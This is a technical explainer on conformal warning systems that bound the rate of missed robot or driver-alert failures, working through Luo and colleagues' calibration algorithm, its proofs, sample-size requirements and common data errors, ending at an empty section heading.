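# Conformal warning systems for robot failures: how to bound the rate of missed warnings

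## What a warning system with a bounded miss rate promises

A conformal warning system is a monitor that runs alongside a robot, or alongside a model that predicts what the robot and its surroundings will do next, and raises an alarm before a failure. It reduces its inputs to one number, a score, and warns when the score falls below a threshold. Many monitors work this way, but in a conformal system an engineer sets the threshold from a small collection of recorded failures, using a statistical method called conformal prediction, so that at most a chosen share of future failures occurs without a warning.

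Engineers have long built fault detectors without a bound on the miss rate, by duplicating hardware, analysing signals, or checking whether readings are physically plausible. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) points out that duplication needs extra components, signal analysis works well only for processes in a steady state, and plausibility checks miss any fault that looks physically possible. Engineers can also compare the robot with a model of its dynamics (the rule by which robot and surroundings move from one state to the next), but the model must be very accurate. Learned components make all of this harder because nobody can derive from first principles when a neural network will go wrong. The evidence has to come from data, and failure data is hard to collect because it requires events such as dropped boxes and near-crashes.

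Luo and colleagues asked whether 30 recorded dangerous situations are enough to tune a warning system to a provable miss rate of 5%. Their answer is yes, for a particular meaning of "provable" that is based on ranks. Luo, Zhao and colleagues first presented this result at a robotics workshop in 2022. Outside robotics, *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a camera-based fire alarm with the same kind of bound on its miss rate.

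### The driver alert

Luo and colleagues use as their working example a car that alerts its driver when another car is about to come too close. The system has its current observations, X, such as the positions of the cars around it. A prediction model turns X into a predicted future, Y, which consists of the paths those cars will take over some time horizon. The system must decide whether to alert the driver before it can observe the true future, Z, which may differ from Y. For example, a neighbouring car may drift right after the model predicted it would drift left.

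The true safety score, f(Z), is computed from what actually happens, for instance the closest distance to another car. If it falls below a fixed limit f0, the situation counts as a failure, whether or not the cars touch. The predicted safety score, g(Y), is available beforehand. In the driver alert, it is the same distance measured on the predicted paths. For both scores, lower values indicate more danger. In their driving experiments, Luo and colleagues took the predicted paths from Trajectron++, an off-the-shelf model that forecasts how road users will move. They weighted the distance so that a car along the line of travel counts as closer than a car equally far off to the side.

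The two scores can have different formulas. For a robot that picks up objects, Luo and colleagues used a neural network's estimate of the probability of a successful grasp as g(Y), while the true outcome was whether the robot picked up and transported the object.

If the predictions were perfect, the engineer could warn whenever g(Y) fell below f0. But other drivers do unexpected things, so a situation can end at one metre after the model predicted eleven. The limit f0 defines a failure. Calibration has to find a separate alarm threshold on g(Y), which is usually more cautious.

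Both Y and Z describe the future *in the absence of a warning*. But a warning can prompt a person to take over, stop the robot, or hand control to a backup controller that moves slowly and keeps its distance. (Luo and colleagues discuss alerts to people, but their definition doesn't specify what happens after the alarm.) Suppose the driver hears the beep, brakes, and the other car passes at a safe distance. By the definition, this was a failure that the system caught, but a log of the drive would show only a safe moment and an apparently needless beep. Calibration data therefore has to come from runs in which no warning interfered. A system in service that prevents failures leaves fewer of the records needed to recalibrate it later.

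### Two error rates

Write w(Y) = 1 if the system warns and w(Y) = 0 if it stays silent. The miss rate is the share of failures that occur without a warning:

Pr[ w(Y) = 0 | f(Z) < f0 ]

The false-alarm rate is the share of safe situations in which the system warns anyway:

Pr[ w(Y) = 1 | f(Z) ≥ f0 ]

The vertical bar means "given that", and each rate has its own denominator. In 10,000 driving situations, of which 200 would end in failure, a system with a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1% misses 10 failures and catches 190. It also beeps in 98 of the 9,800 safe situations, so about a third of all beeps are needless even though the false-alarm rate is 1%. When the system is silent, the chance of a failure is 10 in 9,712, or about 0.1%. A driver may care more about this chance than about the miss rate, but it depends on how rare failures are, and a bound on the miss rate does not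 determine it.

The requirement that Luo and colleagues set is that a failure is preceded by a warning with probability at least 1 minus epsilon, where epsilon is the target miss rate:

Pr[ w(Y) = 1 | f(Z) < f0 ] ≥ 1 − epsilon

A bound on the miss rate is easy to satisfy on its own. A system that always warns has a miss rate of zero, so it meets the requirement for every epsilon, but drivers would soon switch it off. A system that ignores the road and warns at random 95% of the time has a miss rate of only 5%, because a warning precedes any failure with probability 95%, but its false-alarm rate is 95%. The bound is useful only if the false-alarm rate is tolerable, and the false-alarm rate depends on how well g(Y) separates failures from safe situations.

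Luo and colleagues give false alarms lower priority because an unnecessary warning might only be an inconvenience, while a missing one can be catastrophic. That seems right when the warning is a beep, but less obviously so when it triggers an automatic emergency stop on a motorway.

### Why ranks are enough

The guarantee needs one assumption, exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are too, although they are not independent, because each card dealt changes what remains. For the driver alert, the assumption means that if the new failure were shuffled in among the recorded ones, nobody could identify it better than by guessing.

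A consequence is that the new failure's score is equally likely to hold any rank among the scores. Suppose the limit f0 is 2 metres, an engineer has recorded four failures, and a fifth is about to happen. The five predicted safety scores, in some order, are 3, 4, 6, 7 and 11 metres. (Warning only below 2 metres would have missed all five.) The engineer's rule is to warn whenever the predicted score is no higher than the highest score among the four recorded failures. Any of the five numbers could be the one that arrives last:

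| New failure's score | Recorded scores | Threshold | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4, 6, 7, 11 | 11 | yes |
| 4 | 3, 6, 7, 11 | 11 | yes |
| 6 | 3, 4, 7, 11 | 11 | yes |
| 7 | 3, 4, 6, 11 | 11 | yes |
| 11 | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 7 | no |

Each row has probability one fifth and exactly one row is a miss, so the miss rate is 20%. If the threshold were the second-highest recorded score, the row with 7 would also be a miss and the rate would be 40%. With 19 recorded failures and the highest score as the threshold, a miss happens only when the new score is the highest of the 20, which has probability 5%.

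The sizes of the numbers in the table don't matter, only their order, so the same row would be the miss if 11 were 1,100. The bound on the miss rate also doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the prediction model, which is why conformal prediction suits neural networks that nobody can analyse. A bad model leads to a high threshold and many false alarms. Ties don't weaken the bound, because a new score equal to the highest recorded one still sets off the warning.

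The 20% is an average over which failures the engineer happens to record, as well as over the new failure. If the four recorded failures all happen to have very low scores, the threshold will be low and the system will miss more than 20% of later failures. Statisticians call this kind of average guarantee "marginal".

Exchangeability is weaker than independence, but it is still a strong assumption that data collection can easily violate. Luo and colleagues used datasets of recorded drives such as nuScenes, which has 952 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore. Trajectories within a scene resemble each other, so they drew one at random from each scene. They also excluded the scenes used to train Trajectron++ from the calibration set. A model tends to do better on data it was trained on, so including those scenes would have made their failure scores misleadingly low, which would have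 made the threshold too low as well.

In use, the warning system will evaluate several moments from the same drive, and those moments depend on one another. Luo and colleagues correctly reply that the argument only needs each new case, taken alone, to be exchangeable with the calibration set. The bound therefore holds for each failure individually, but misses may still come in clusters. Some departures from exchangeability are harder to address. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), on two-armed robots, lists changing surroundings, operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons why conformal guarantees do not strictly hold in deployment.

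### Calibrating on failures alone

The bound on misses depends on every number in the table coming from a failure. Conformal prediction usually pools all the data and bounds the overall error rate, which is nearly useless for rare events. In the example with 200 failures among 10,000 situations, a monitor that never warns is wrong 2% of the time, so it meets a 5% bound on overall error even though it misses every failure.

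Vovk (2018), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows a milder version of the problem on a collection of 4,601 emails. His predictor outputs a set of plausible labels for each message and makes an error when the set omits the true label. He calibrated it at a 5% error level and averaged the results over eight random splits of the data. The overall error rate was 5.75%, close to the target, but the rate was 3.64% on legitimate mail and 9.06% on spam. When he calibrated each class separately, the rates were 5.10% and 5.15%.

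The second procedure is class-conditional calibration, also known as Mondrian conformal prediction. It sorts the data into groups and ranks each new case only against recorded cases in its own group. The rank argument still holds within the group of failures because reordering only the failures is one way of reordering the whole sequence, so the failures remain exchangeable with one another. Luo and colleagues ignore the safe situations and rank the predicted score of a new situation only against the scores of the M recorded failures, called the calibration failures below.

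Discarding the safe data shrinks the sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the effective sample size is the number of cases in the group, here the failures, and that the method becomes useful only at around 1/epsilon of them. A million kilometres without a failure therefore do not improve the bound. With four calibration failures and a target of 5%, the only warning system of this kind that guarantees the target is one that always warns.

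However, safe situations do not affect the threshold, so failures can be far more common in the calibration data than on the road. Luo and colleagues checked this on nuScenes by deleting safe examples, and the results did not change qualitatively. A test crew can therefore seek out failures deliberately, provided they are of the same kind, and in the same proportions, as those the system will meet. Near-misses staged with a foam dummy in a car park probably do not meet this condition.

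The bound on the miss rate is also an average over all failures. A miss rate of 5% overall could mean 2% in dry weather and 20% in rain, if a sixth of failures happen in rain. Luo and colleagues list as future work a guarantee that holds in each condition. Calibrating separately on wet-weather and dry-weather failures would provide one, but the engineer would then need about 20 failures of each kind.

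Many robotics papers calibrate on successful rollouts (complete runs of a robot's policy) instead of failed ones. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), for example, sets its thresholds this way, which bounds the chance of flagging a run that would have succeeded but does not bound the miss rate.

### Thresholds picked by eye

The common way to set an alarm threshold is to try many values on a validation set, plot the miss rate against the false-alarm rate (a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve) and pick a point that looks good. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses conformal prediction partly to avoid this "arbitrary, task-specific manual tuning". A more serious problem is that the curve only estimates the true error rates, and with few failures the estimate makes the system look better than it is.

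Suppose an engineer has 30 recorded failures, wants a miss rate of 5%, and lowers the threshold until the system misses one of the 30. The curve shows a miss rate of 3.3%, apparently below the target. But by the rank argument, the system misses a new failure if its score is the highest or second-highest of 31, which has probability 2/31, or 6.5%. Setting the threshold at the highest recorded score instead reduces this to 1/31, or 3.2%. Vovk describes the same correction. For M recorded failures, the threshold is still read off the ranked scores, but its rank is epsilon times (M + 1), rounded down, instead of roughly epsilon times M. *Robot-WATCHDOG*, which calibrates on successful runs, omits the correction and accordingly treats its error level as approximate.

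Few robotics teams have 1,000 recorded failures, but for those that do, the correction hardly matters, because 50 misses on the curve (5%) correspond to a true average miss rate of 5.1%.

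## Setting the alarm threshold from recorded failures

Warning at every score up to the highest recorded one gives a miss rate of 1/(M + 1), whatever rate the engineer wanted. Luo and colleagues' Algorithm 1 works for any target rate. It takes the recorded data and one new prediction and returns 1 (warn) or 0 (stay silent) rather than a threshold, so the car runs it again for every new prediction.

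### Algorithm 1 line by line

The inputs on line 1 are recorded pairs of a predicted future Y and a true future Z, the true safety score f with its limit f0, the predicted safety score g, and the new prediction. The engineer also chooses epsilon.

Line 2 keeps the recorded situations that ended in failure, f(Z) < f0, and computes the predicted safety score g(Y) for each. This produces a list of M scores, one for each calibration failure. The later steps don't use the true outcomes.

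Line 3 draws a random whole number U to break ties. If j recorded scores equal the new one, U is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to j, so U is 0 when there are no ties.

Line 4 turns the rank of the new score into a fraction:

q = (number of recorded scores below the new one + U + 1) / (M + 1)

Line 5 warns if q is at most 1 − epsilon.

For example, suppose four recorded failures had predicted distances of 3, 4, 7 and 11 metres, and the target is 20%. A new prediction of 6 metres is above two of the recorded distances, so q is 3/5 and the system warns. At 9 metres q is 4/5 and the system still warns. At 12 metres q is 5/5 and it does not warn. A prediction of exactly 11 metres ties with a recorded distance, so q is 4/5 or 5/5 with equal probability and the system warns half the time.

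Ties are rare when the score is a distance, but a neural network may output the same probability, such as 1.00, for many different situations. If a useless score gives every situation the same number, then with 19 failures and epsilon at 5%, U is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 19, and the system warns at random 95% of the time. To avoid random alarms, an engineer can drop line 3 and treat every tie as a warning, which can only lower the miss rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores, which breaks ties at random, as U does.

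The limit f0 in line 2 also determines how many failures there are to calibrate on. An engineer with too few failures can raise f0 from 2 metres to 5, so that milder near-misses count as failures. The bound then applies to the miss rate across all situations that end below 5 metres. It does not separately bound the miss rate among those that end below 2 metres, though these are hopefully easier to spot.

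### Why the miss rate stays below epsilon + 1/(M + 1)

Luo and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that Algorithm 1 has a miss rate of at most epsilon + 1/(M + 1). The proof starts from a new situation that will end in failure.

1. Put the new failure's score in a bag with the M recorded ones. By exchangeability, it is equally likely to be any of the M + 1 scores in the bag.
2. Let R be the number of recorded scores below the new one, plus U. Without ties, R is simply the new score's place in the order, so it is equally likely to be 0, 1, and so on up to M. If s of the scores in the bag are equal, the new score is one of them with probability s/(M + 1), and U spreads it evenly over their s places. Each place still has probability 1/(M + 1).
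3. The system stays silent when R + 1 is greater than (1 − epsilon)(M + 1). Of the M + 1 possible values of R + 1, the number above this line is epsilon(M + 1), rounded up to a whole number.
4. Rounding up adds less than 1. So fewer than epsilon(M + 1) + 1 of the M + 1 equally likely values lead to a miss, and dividing by M + 1 gives a miss rate below epsilon + 1/(M + 1).
5. The bound holds for every possible bag, so it also holds on average over bags.

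The extra 1/(M + 1), which Luo and colleagues call the discretization error, comes entirely from the rounding. It matters when M is small. With 30 failures and epsilon at 5%, epsilon(M + 1) is 1.55, which rounds up to 2, so the algorithm misses 2 failures in 31, or 6.5%, the same rate as the threshold picked by eye. To stay within the target, Luo and colleagues replace epsilon in line 5 with epsilon − 1/(M + 1), which makes the bound epsilon.

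### The direct rule

The calibration failures do not change from one prediction to the next, so the engineer can compute a threshold once and store it. Sort the M failure scores from lowest to highest and compute

k = (M + 1)(1 − epsilon), rounded up

The system warns whenever the new score is at most the k-th smallest recorded score. If k is larger than M, there is no k-th smallest score, so the system always warns. This is the standard rule of split conformal prediction, the common variant that uses separate data for training and calibration.

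Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it in several ways, and the shortest proof has two steps. First, the new score is at most the k-th smallest of the M recorded scores exactly when it is at most the k-th smallest of all M + 1 scores. Second, by exchangeability, the probability of this is k/(M + 1), or more if there are ties. This is at least 1 − epsilon because k is rounded up.

The direct rule and Algorithm 1 start from the same number, (M + 1)(1 − epsilon), and differ only in the rounding. Algorithm 1 without the correction rounds it down, which is why it can exceed the target. With the correction, it rounds down and then adds 1. The corrected version therefore agrees with the direct rule unless (M + 1)(1 − epsilon) is already a whole number, in which case it goes one rank higher than it needs to. For a 5% target:

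| Failures M | (M + 1) × 0.95 | Algorithm 1, uncorrected | Direct rule | Algorithm 1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.45 | highest score, misses 1 in 11 | always warns | always warns |
| 18 | 18.05 | highest score, misses 1 in 19 | always warns | always warns |
| 19 | 19 | highest score, misses 1 in 20 | highest score, misses 1 in 20 | always warns |
| 30 | 29.45 | second-highest, misses 2 in 31 | highest score, misses 1 in 31 | highest score, misses 1 in 31 |
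| 39 | 38 | second-highest, misses 2 in 40 | second-highest, misses 2 in 40 | highest score, misses 1 in 40 |
| 99 | 95 | fifth-highest, misses 5 in 100 | fifth-highest, misses 5 in 100 | fourth-highest, misses 4 in 100 |

These miss rates are averages over calibration sets, and any one calibrated system's rate can be well above or below them. They also assume no ties between scores.

The correction gives up a rank only in the rows with 19, 39 and 99 failures. *Multi Split Conformal Prediction* (2021) proves that, without ties, the direct rule's error rate equals the target when the target is a multiple of 1/(M + 1) and is below it otherwise. In these rows the target is such a multiple, so the direct rule needs no margin. With 19 failures, giving up a rank turns a working monitor into one that alarms constantly. There is no good reason to use the correction if the direct rule is available.

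### The minimum number of failures

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) calls a combination of sample size and error level "feasible" when k is at most the number of calibration points. For a warning system, M must therefore be at least 1/epsilon − 1, which is 9 failures for a 10% target, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. The corrected Algorithm 1 needs one more failure in each case.

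Luo and colleagues recommend collecting somewhat more than the minimum number of failures, about 1.5/epsilon − 1, or roughly 30 for a 5% target. (Their text says "5% false positive rate" here, which must be a slip for "false negative".) From 19 failures to 38, the direct rule sets the threshold at the highest recorded score, and each additional failure can only raise that score or leave it unchanged. Going from 19 failures to 30 therefore lowers the average miss rate from 5% to 3.2%, but produces more false alarms on average. The threshold moves to the second-highest score only at the 39th failure.

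An engineer with 30 failures who wants a miss rate of exactly 5% could calibrate on a random 19 of them, which keeps the guarantee valid. Another option is to choose the threshold at random for each new situation, using the highest of the 30 scores 45% of the time and the second-highest otherwise. Most people would probably always use the highest score and accept the lower miss rate.

Conformal p-values give another way to see where the minimum comes from. For each new prediction, compute

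p = (number of recorded scores at or above the new one + 1) / (M + 1)

The direct rule stays silent exactly when p is at most epsilon. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that a p-value of this kind tests whether a new case fits in with the recorded ones. Here the recorded cases are all failures, so staying silent means rejecting the hypothesis that the new situation is a failure. With M recorded failures, p cannot be lower than 1/(M + 1). With 18 failures the minimum is 5.3%, so at a 5% target the system always warns, however safe the prediction looks. If the system logs p and not only the warnings, the engineer can later see what it would have done at other targets.

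Teams that already tune thresholds on a curve of recorded misses can keep their tools and aim for a lower miss rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the direct rule is equivalent to choosing the least cautious threshold whose miss rate on the calibration failures is at most epsilon − (1 − epsilon)/M. A 5% target allows no misses in 30 recorded failures, one in 39, or four in 99.

### What the experiments checked

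Luo and colleagues ran Algorithm 1 on two driving datasets, nuScenes and one from Lyft, with roughly 50 to 70 calibration failures in each run. In every setting, the miss rate averaged over 100 random splits stayed within the bound of Proposition 1 and came within 1 or 2% of epsilon. For robotic grasping, they used about 500,000 simulated pick attempts, half of them for calibration, which made the discretization error negligible. The miss rate matched epsilon at both 5% and 10%.

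In every trial, Luo and colleagues randomly shuffled the data before splitting it into calibration and test sets. Shuffling guarantees that the two sets are exchangeable, so the theorem already predicts the outcome. The experiments confirm that the code is correct and that 50 failures are enough to set a usable threshold, but they can't show whether later failures will be exchangeable with earlier ones.

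### A lower limit on false alarms

With fewer than 19 recorded failures and a 5% target, the direct rule always warns. A rule that adds random warnings can meet the target without always warning. Suppose the engineer has recorded 10 failures. In each new situation, the system warns with probability 45% regardless of the score, and otherwise warns only if the score is at most the highest among the recorded failures. The score check alone would miss 1 failure in 11. Because the system uses this check only 55% of the time, the miss rate is 0.55 × 1/11, or 5%. But at least 45% of safe situations set off an alarm.

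In an appendix, Luo and colleagues prove that rules of this type can't improve on that. The false-alarm rate is at least

1 − (M + 1) epsilon

The proof covers rules that work as follows. With probability 1 − c, the system warns without using any data. Otherwise, it counts how many recorded failures score higher than the new situation and warns if that count is on a fixed list.

If every count on the list leads to a warning, the system always warns and the false-alarm rate is 100%. Otherwise at least one count leads to silence. For a new failure each count has probability 1/(M + 1), so the miss rate is at least c/(M + 1). The target requires the miss rate to be at most epsilon, so c is at most (M + 1) epsilon. Blind warnings are as frequent in safe situations as in dangerous ones, so the false-alarm rate is at least 1 − c, which is at least 1 − (M + 1) epsilon.

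For a 5% target, the lower limit on the false-alarm rate is 95% with no recorded failures, 70% with 5, 45% with 10 and 20% with 15. With 19 or more, the limit is zero and no longer constrains the rate.

The proof covers only rules that use the order of the scores and ignore their sizes. A rule that also used the sizes might do better, for example by treating a prediction of 80 metres as safe when ten failures all scored between 3 and 11 metres. Luo and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that any rule whose bound on misses holds for every distribution of scores should use only their order. If they are right, the limit applies to all such rules.

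This proof relies mostly on a shuffling argument that Angelopoulos and colleagues use for a different theorem. Suppose a rule keeps its miss rate within epsilon, here 5%, for every exchangeable distribution of failures, and ignores the order in which the engineer recorded them. The ten recorded failures and the 80-metre prediction make a list of eleven. One exchangeable distribution consists of these eleven in random order. Under it, the 80-metre prediction comes last, as the new failure, with probability 1/11. If the rule is silent on it with probability s, that case alone adds s/11 to the miss rate, so s can be at most 11 × 5%, or 55%. The rule therefore warns about the 80-metre prediction at least 45% of the time, and the same reasoning applies to any other safe situation.

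The limit does not apply to rules that guarantee their miss rate only for independent draws, which is a weaker guarantee. An engineer can also avoid the limit by assuming something about failures, for instance that none will have a predicted distance above 50 metres, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

### Data errors that void the bound

All of these results assume exchangeability, but neither Algorithm 1 nor the direct rule checks it. Both treat thirty scores from three drives the same as thirty scores from thirty drives, even though scores from the same few drives may not be exchangeable with a score from a new drive.

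Probably the easiest mistake is counting several snippets of one scene as separate failures, because one bad encounter can produce dozens of dangerous-looking moments. For example, 20 failure scores might come from 5 scenes, with 4 nearly identical snippets in each. An engineer who sets the threshold at the highest score expects to miss 1 failure in 21, or 4.8%. But there are effectively only 5 scores, so a failure from a new scene exceeds them all, and is missed, with probability 1/6, or 17%. Real snippets differ more, so the true rate would probably fall between the two.

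Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing one trajectory at random from each scene. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) analyses such subsampling for grouped data in general, along with a variant that discards less of the data. The variant repeats the random draw many times, computes a p-value for each draw and averages the p-values. A warning system built this way would issue no warning when the average falls below epsilon.

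Averaging makes the result depend less on a single random draw, but it doubles the provable error bound to 2 epsilon. In practice, the error stays close to epsilon. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, an engineer would have to set epsilon to 2.5%, which requires more than 39 scenes regardless of how many snippets each scene contains.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) proposes a version of conformal prediction that uses the repeated measurements instead of discarding them. It leaves open how to balance the number of groups against the number of measurements in each. For a test crew with a fixed budget, the minimum above is a reason to favour more scenes rather than more measurements per scene.

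A subtler error is to set the threshold using failures that also helped to train the score, which makes the threshold too low for new failures. Avoiding this error can leave much less data for calibration. In nuScenes, 697 of the 952 scenes had been used to train the Trajectron++ model, so they couldn't be used for calibration.

Training here includes any choice that depends on the calibration failures. An engineer who tries ten candidate scores on the same 19 failures and keeps the one with the fewest false alarms has fitted the score to those failures, even if no network was retrained. To avoid this, the engineer can choose the score using other data and calibrate once at the end.

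Full conformal prediction uses every failure both to train the score and to set the threshold. A warning system using it would have to add each new situation to the training set as if it were a failure, refit the score, and then rank the situation against the recorded failures. That may be feasible for a very simple score, but hardly for a neural network in a moving car.

Selecting failures by hand can increase the rate of missed warnings the most. Suppose a team has 100 recorded failures and picks the 19 clearest examples, which happen to have the 19 lowest predicted safety scores. The threshold is then the 19th-lowest score of 100, and the system misses 82 failures in 101, although the direct rule gives a bound of 1 in 20.

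Deleting even one failure can raise the rate of missed warnings. If an engineer records 20 failures and deletes the one with the highest score because it looks like a sensor glitch, the threshold set from the remaining 19 misses 2 in 21 failures, or 9.5%. The deleted failure was the most informative of the 20 because it showed that the prediction model can be confident and wrong.

Selection can also make the warning system too cautious. If the only failures on file are those that an older monitor missed, their scores on a similar measure will tend to be high, so the new system will have a low miss rate but too many false alarms.

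Some runs can legitimately be excluded, such as those in which the camera was unplugged. The engineer should write down the exclusion rule before looking at any scores and apply it to every record. The bound then covers only failures that the rule would keep, so a failure with an unplugged camera needs a separate check.

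## How many recorded failures are needed, and for which guarantee

With 30 recorded failures and the threshold set at the highest of their scores, a warning system misses 3.2% of failures on average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have recorded. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) describes this usual guarantee as one for "a not-yet-calibrated conformal predictor". But a manufacturer records one set, computes one threshold and installs it in every car. If that set is unlucky, the threshold is too low in every car until the next calibration.

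A per-system guarantee applies to the one system the engineer has calibrated. With probability at least 1 − delta over the calibration data, that system's miss rate is at most epsilon. Delta is the accepted chance that the recorded failures were misleading. Learning theorists call guarantees of this form "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The engineer still picks one of the sorted failure scores as the threshold, but usually has to pick a higher one, and needs more recorded failures before any score is high enough.

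### The miss rate of one calibrated system

Suppose that the scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur, and that the failures are independent draws from one distribution. Replace each failure's score by its percentile, meaning the share of all possible failures that score lower. The percentile of a random failure is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A system whose threshold is the k-th smallest recorded score catches the failures that score lower than this, so its detection rate equals the percentile of the k-th smallest recorded score. In other words, the detection rate is the k-th smallest of M random numbers between 0 and 1, which follows a Beta distribution:

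detection rate ~ Beta(k, M + 1 − k)

The density at x is proportional to x^(k − 1) × (1 − x)^(M − k), because k − 1 of the numbers have to fall below x and M − k above it. The mean is k/(M + 1), which is the average guarantee. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the average guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail gives the chance that an unlucky calibration leaves the detection rate well below it. The distribution depends on M and k alone, so a better prediction model doesn't make it narrower. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if there are ties, the detection rate is at least as good as the Beta distribution implies.

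*Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits the result to the 2012 conference version of the paper by Vovk on conditional validity. Vovk states it in an equivalent form that is easier to calculate with. Pick a miss rate E, and call a failure deceptive if its score is among the highest E of all failures. If the threshold is the j-th highest recorded score, the system's miss rate exceeds E exactly when at most j − 1 of the recorded failures are deceptive. The number of deceptive failures among M independent ones follows a binomial distribution, so any spreadsheet can compute the probability. (Vovk notes that this also follows from the much older theory of tolerance regions.)

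When the threshold is the highest recorded score, the miss rate exceeds E only if none of the M recorded failures is deceptive, which has probability (1 − E)^M. With 30 failures, the miss rate exceeds 5% with probability 0.95^30, or about 21%, and exceeds 10% with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%. For other sample sizes:

| Failures M | Threshold | Average miss rate | Chance that it exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 10% | 95% of systems stay below |
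|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | highest score | 5.0% | 38% | 14% | 14.6% |
| 30 | highest score | 3.2% | 21% | 4% | 9.5% |
| 39 | second-highest | 5.0% | 41% | 9% | 11.6% |
| 99 | fifth-highest | 5.0% | 44% | 3% | 9.0% |
| 59 | highest score | 1.7% | 4.8% | 0.2% | 5.0% |

The rows with 19, 39 and 99 failures use the direct rule for a 5% target and meet it exactly on average. However, around four in ten systems calibrated this way have a true miss rate above 5%. As more failures are recorded, that share rises slowly towards one half, but the systems above 5% exceed it by less.

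Luo and colleagues asked whether 30 failures are enough to prove a miss rate of at most 5%. They are enough if the guarantee is for the average miss rate. For the one system in the car, 30 failures can only prove a miss rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that even if a fixed warning system caught all 30 dangerous situations, nobody could conclude with high confidence that it misses fewer than 5%.

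Researchers in other fields have criticized the same gap. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, consider models that predict stresses in an aircraft. An engineer wants error limits for each region of the airframe but has only a few simulations for some regions. The paper argues that the average guarantee loses its relevance with so little data and proposes a guarantee for each individual system. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of the average guarantee because an unlucky calibration set can lead to poor results for every later patient.

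### 19, 59 or 600 failures

Luo and colleagues claim that conformal calibration needs on the order of 1/epsilon failures, while standard statistical learning needs on the order of 1/epsilon². Their second figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed frequency can stray from the true probability. Take a fixed threshold and count the share of the M recorded failures that it misses. With probability 1 − delta, the true miss rate is at most

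recorded miss rate + √( ln(1/delta) / (2M) )

Even if the threshold misses none of the recorded failures, the square root must be at most epsilon, which requires M ≥ ln(1/delta) / (2 epsilon²). For a 5% target at 95% confidence, this is 600 failures. The average guarantee needs only 19, so conformal calibration seems to reduce the number of recorded failures needed by a factor of about thirty.

Most of that factor is an artefact of the inequality. Hoeffding's margin is the same for every miss rate, so it has to be wide enough for the worst case, a rate near 50%, where counts fluctuate most. Counts of rare events fluctuate much less. The exact calculation for the highest-score threshold requires only that 0.95^M be at most 0.05, which happens at M = 59 (58 failures give 5.1%). The same calculation for other targets, at 95% confidence throughout:

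| Target miss rate | Average guarantee | Per-system, exact | Per-system, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |

The exact number is close to ln(1/delta)/epsilon, so it also grows as 1/epsilon. A per-system guarantee at 95% confidence needs about three times as many failures as the average guarantee, since ln(20) is 3.0. Raising the confidence further takes fairly few extra failures. At a 5% target, 99% confidence takes 90 failures and 99.9% takes 135.

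The Hoeffding margin is the tightest possible up to constants for miss rates near one half, but not for the small rates that a warning system aims for. Luo and colleagues call it the tightest possible up to constants without making this distinction. Vovk had already called the Hoeffding version of his result "somewhat crude" and given another simple formula that does better for small rates. With the highest-score threshold and a 5% target, that formula requires 189 failures.

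They also suggest that tuning a threshold should take at least as many failures as checking one that somebody else has fixed. That seems plausible, but with one score and one threshold the numbers are identical. If a fixed threshold has a miss rate above 5%, it catches 59 new failures in a row with probability below 0.95^59. If the engineer instead places the threshold at the highest of 59 recorded scores, the chance that its miss rate exceeds 5% is 0.95^59 too. Vovk remarks on the close similarity between his guarantee and the ordinary estimate from held-out data. (Tuning does cost something once the engineer also chooses among several scores.)

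An engineer needs more recorded failures if the miss rate must be close to the target, not only below it. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* tabulates the sample sizes. Bringing one system's miss rate within 1 percentage point of a 5% target with 95% probability takes 1,806 failures. Bringing it within half a point takes 7,278, about four times as many. The closer match might matter because a miss rate far below the target usually means more false alarms than the target required.

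The 59-failure system has this problem, since its average miss rate is 1.7%, a third of what the engineer asked for. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) describes a procedure, the Small-Sample Beta Correction, for choosing the least cautious threshold that still meets a per-system target. For a 5% target at 95% confidence, it uses the highest score once there are 59 failures, the second-highest once there are 93 and the third-highest once there are 124. At those counts, the direct rule would use the third-highest, fourth-highest and sixth-highest scores. With 59 failures, the third-highest score leaves a 43% chance that the system's miss rate is above 5%. How many more false alarms the correction causes than the direct rule depends on how well the score separates failures from safe situations.

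*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the Beta distribution in the same way to choose the size of calibration sets for predicting the region a system can reach, a task in control engineering.

The per-system guarantee also needs a stronger assumption. Vovk's proof assumes independent draws. *Universal distribution* relaxes this somewhat by showing that the Beta distribution still describes the long-run detection rate if the calibration failures and all future failures together form one exchangeable sequence. The average guarantee needs a weaker assumption, which applies to each future failure separately. That assumption allows all the future failures to come from a single foggy drive, and the system might then catch all of them or none.

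### The spread in the Lyft experiment

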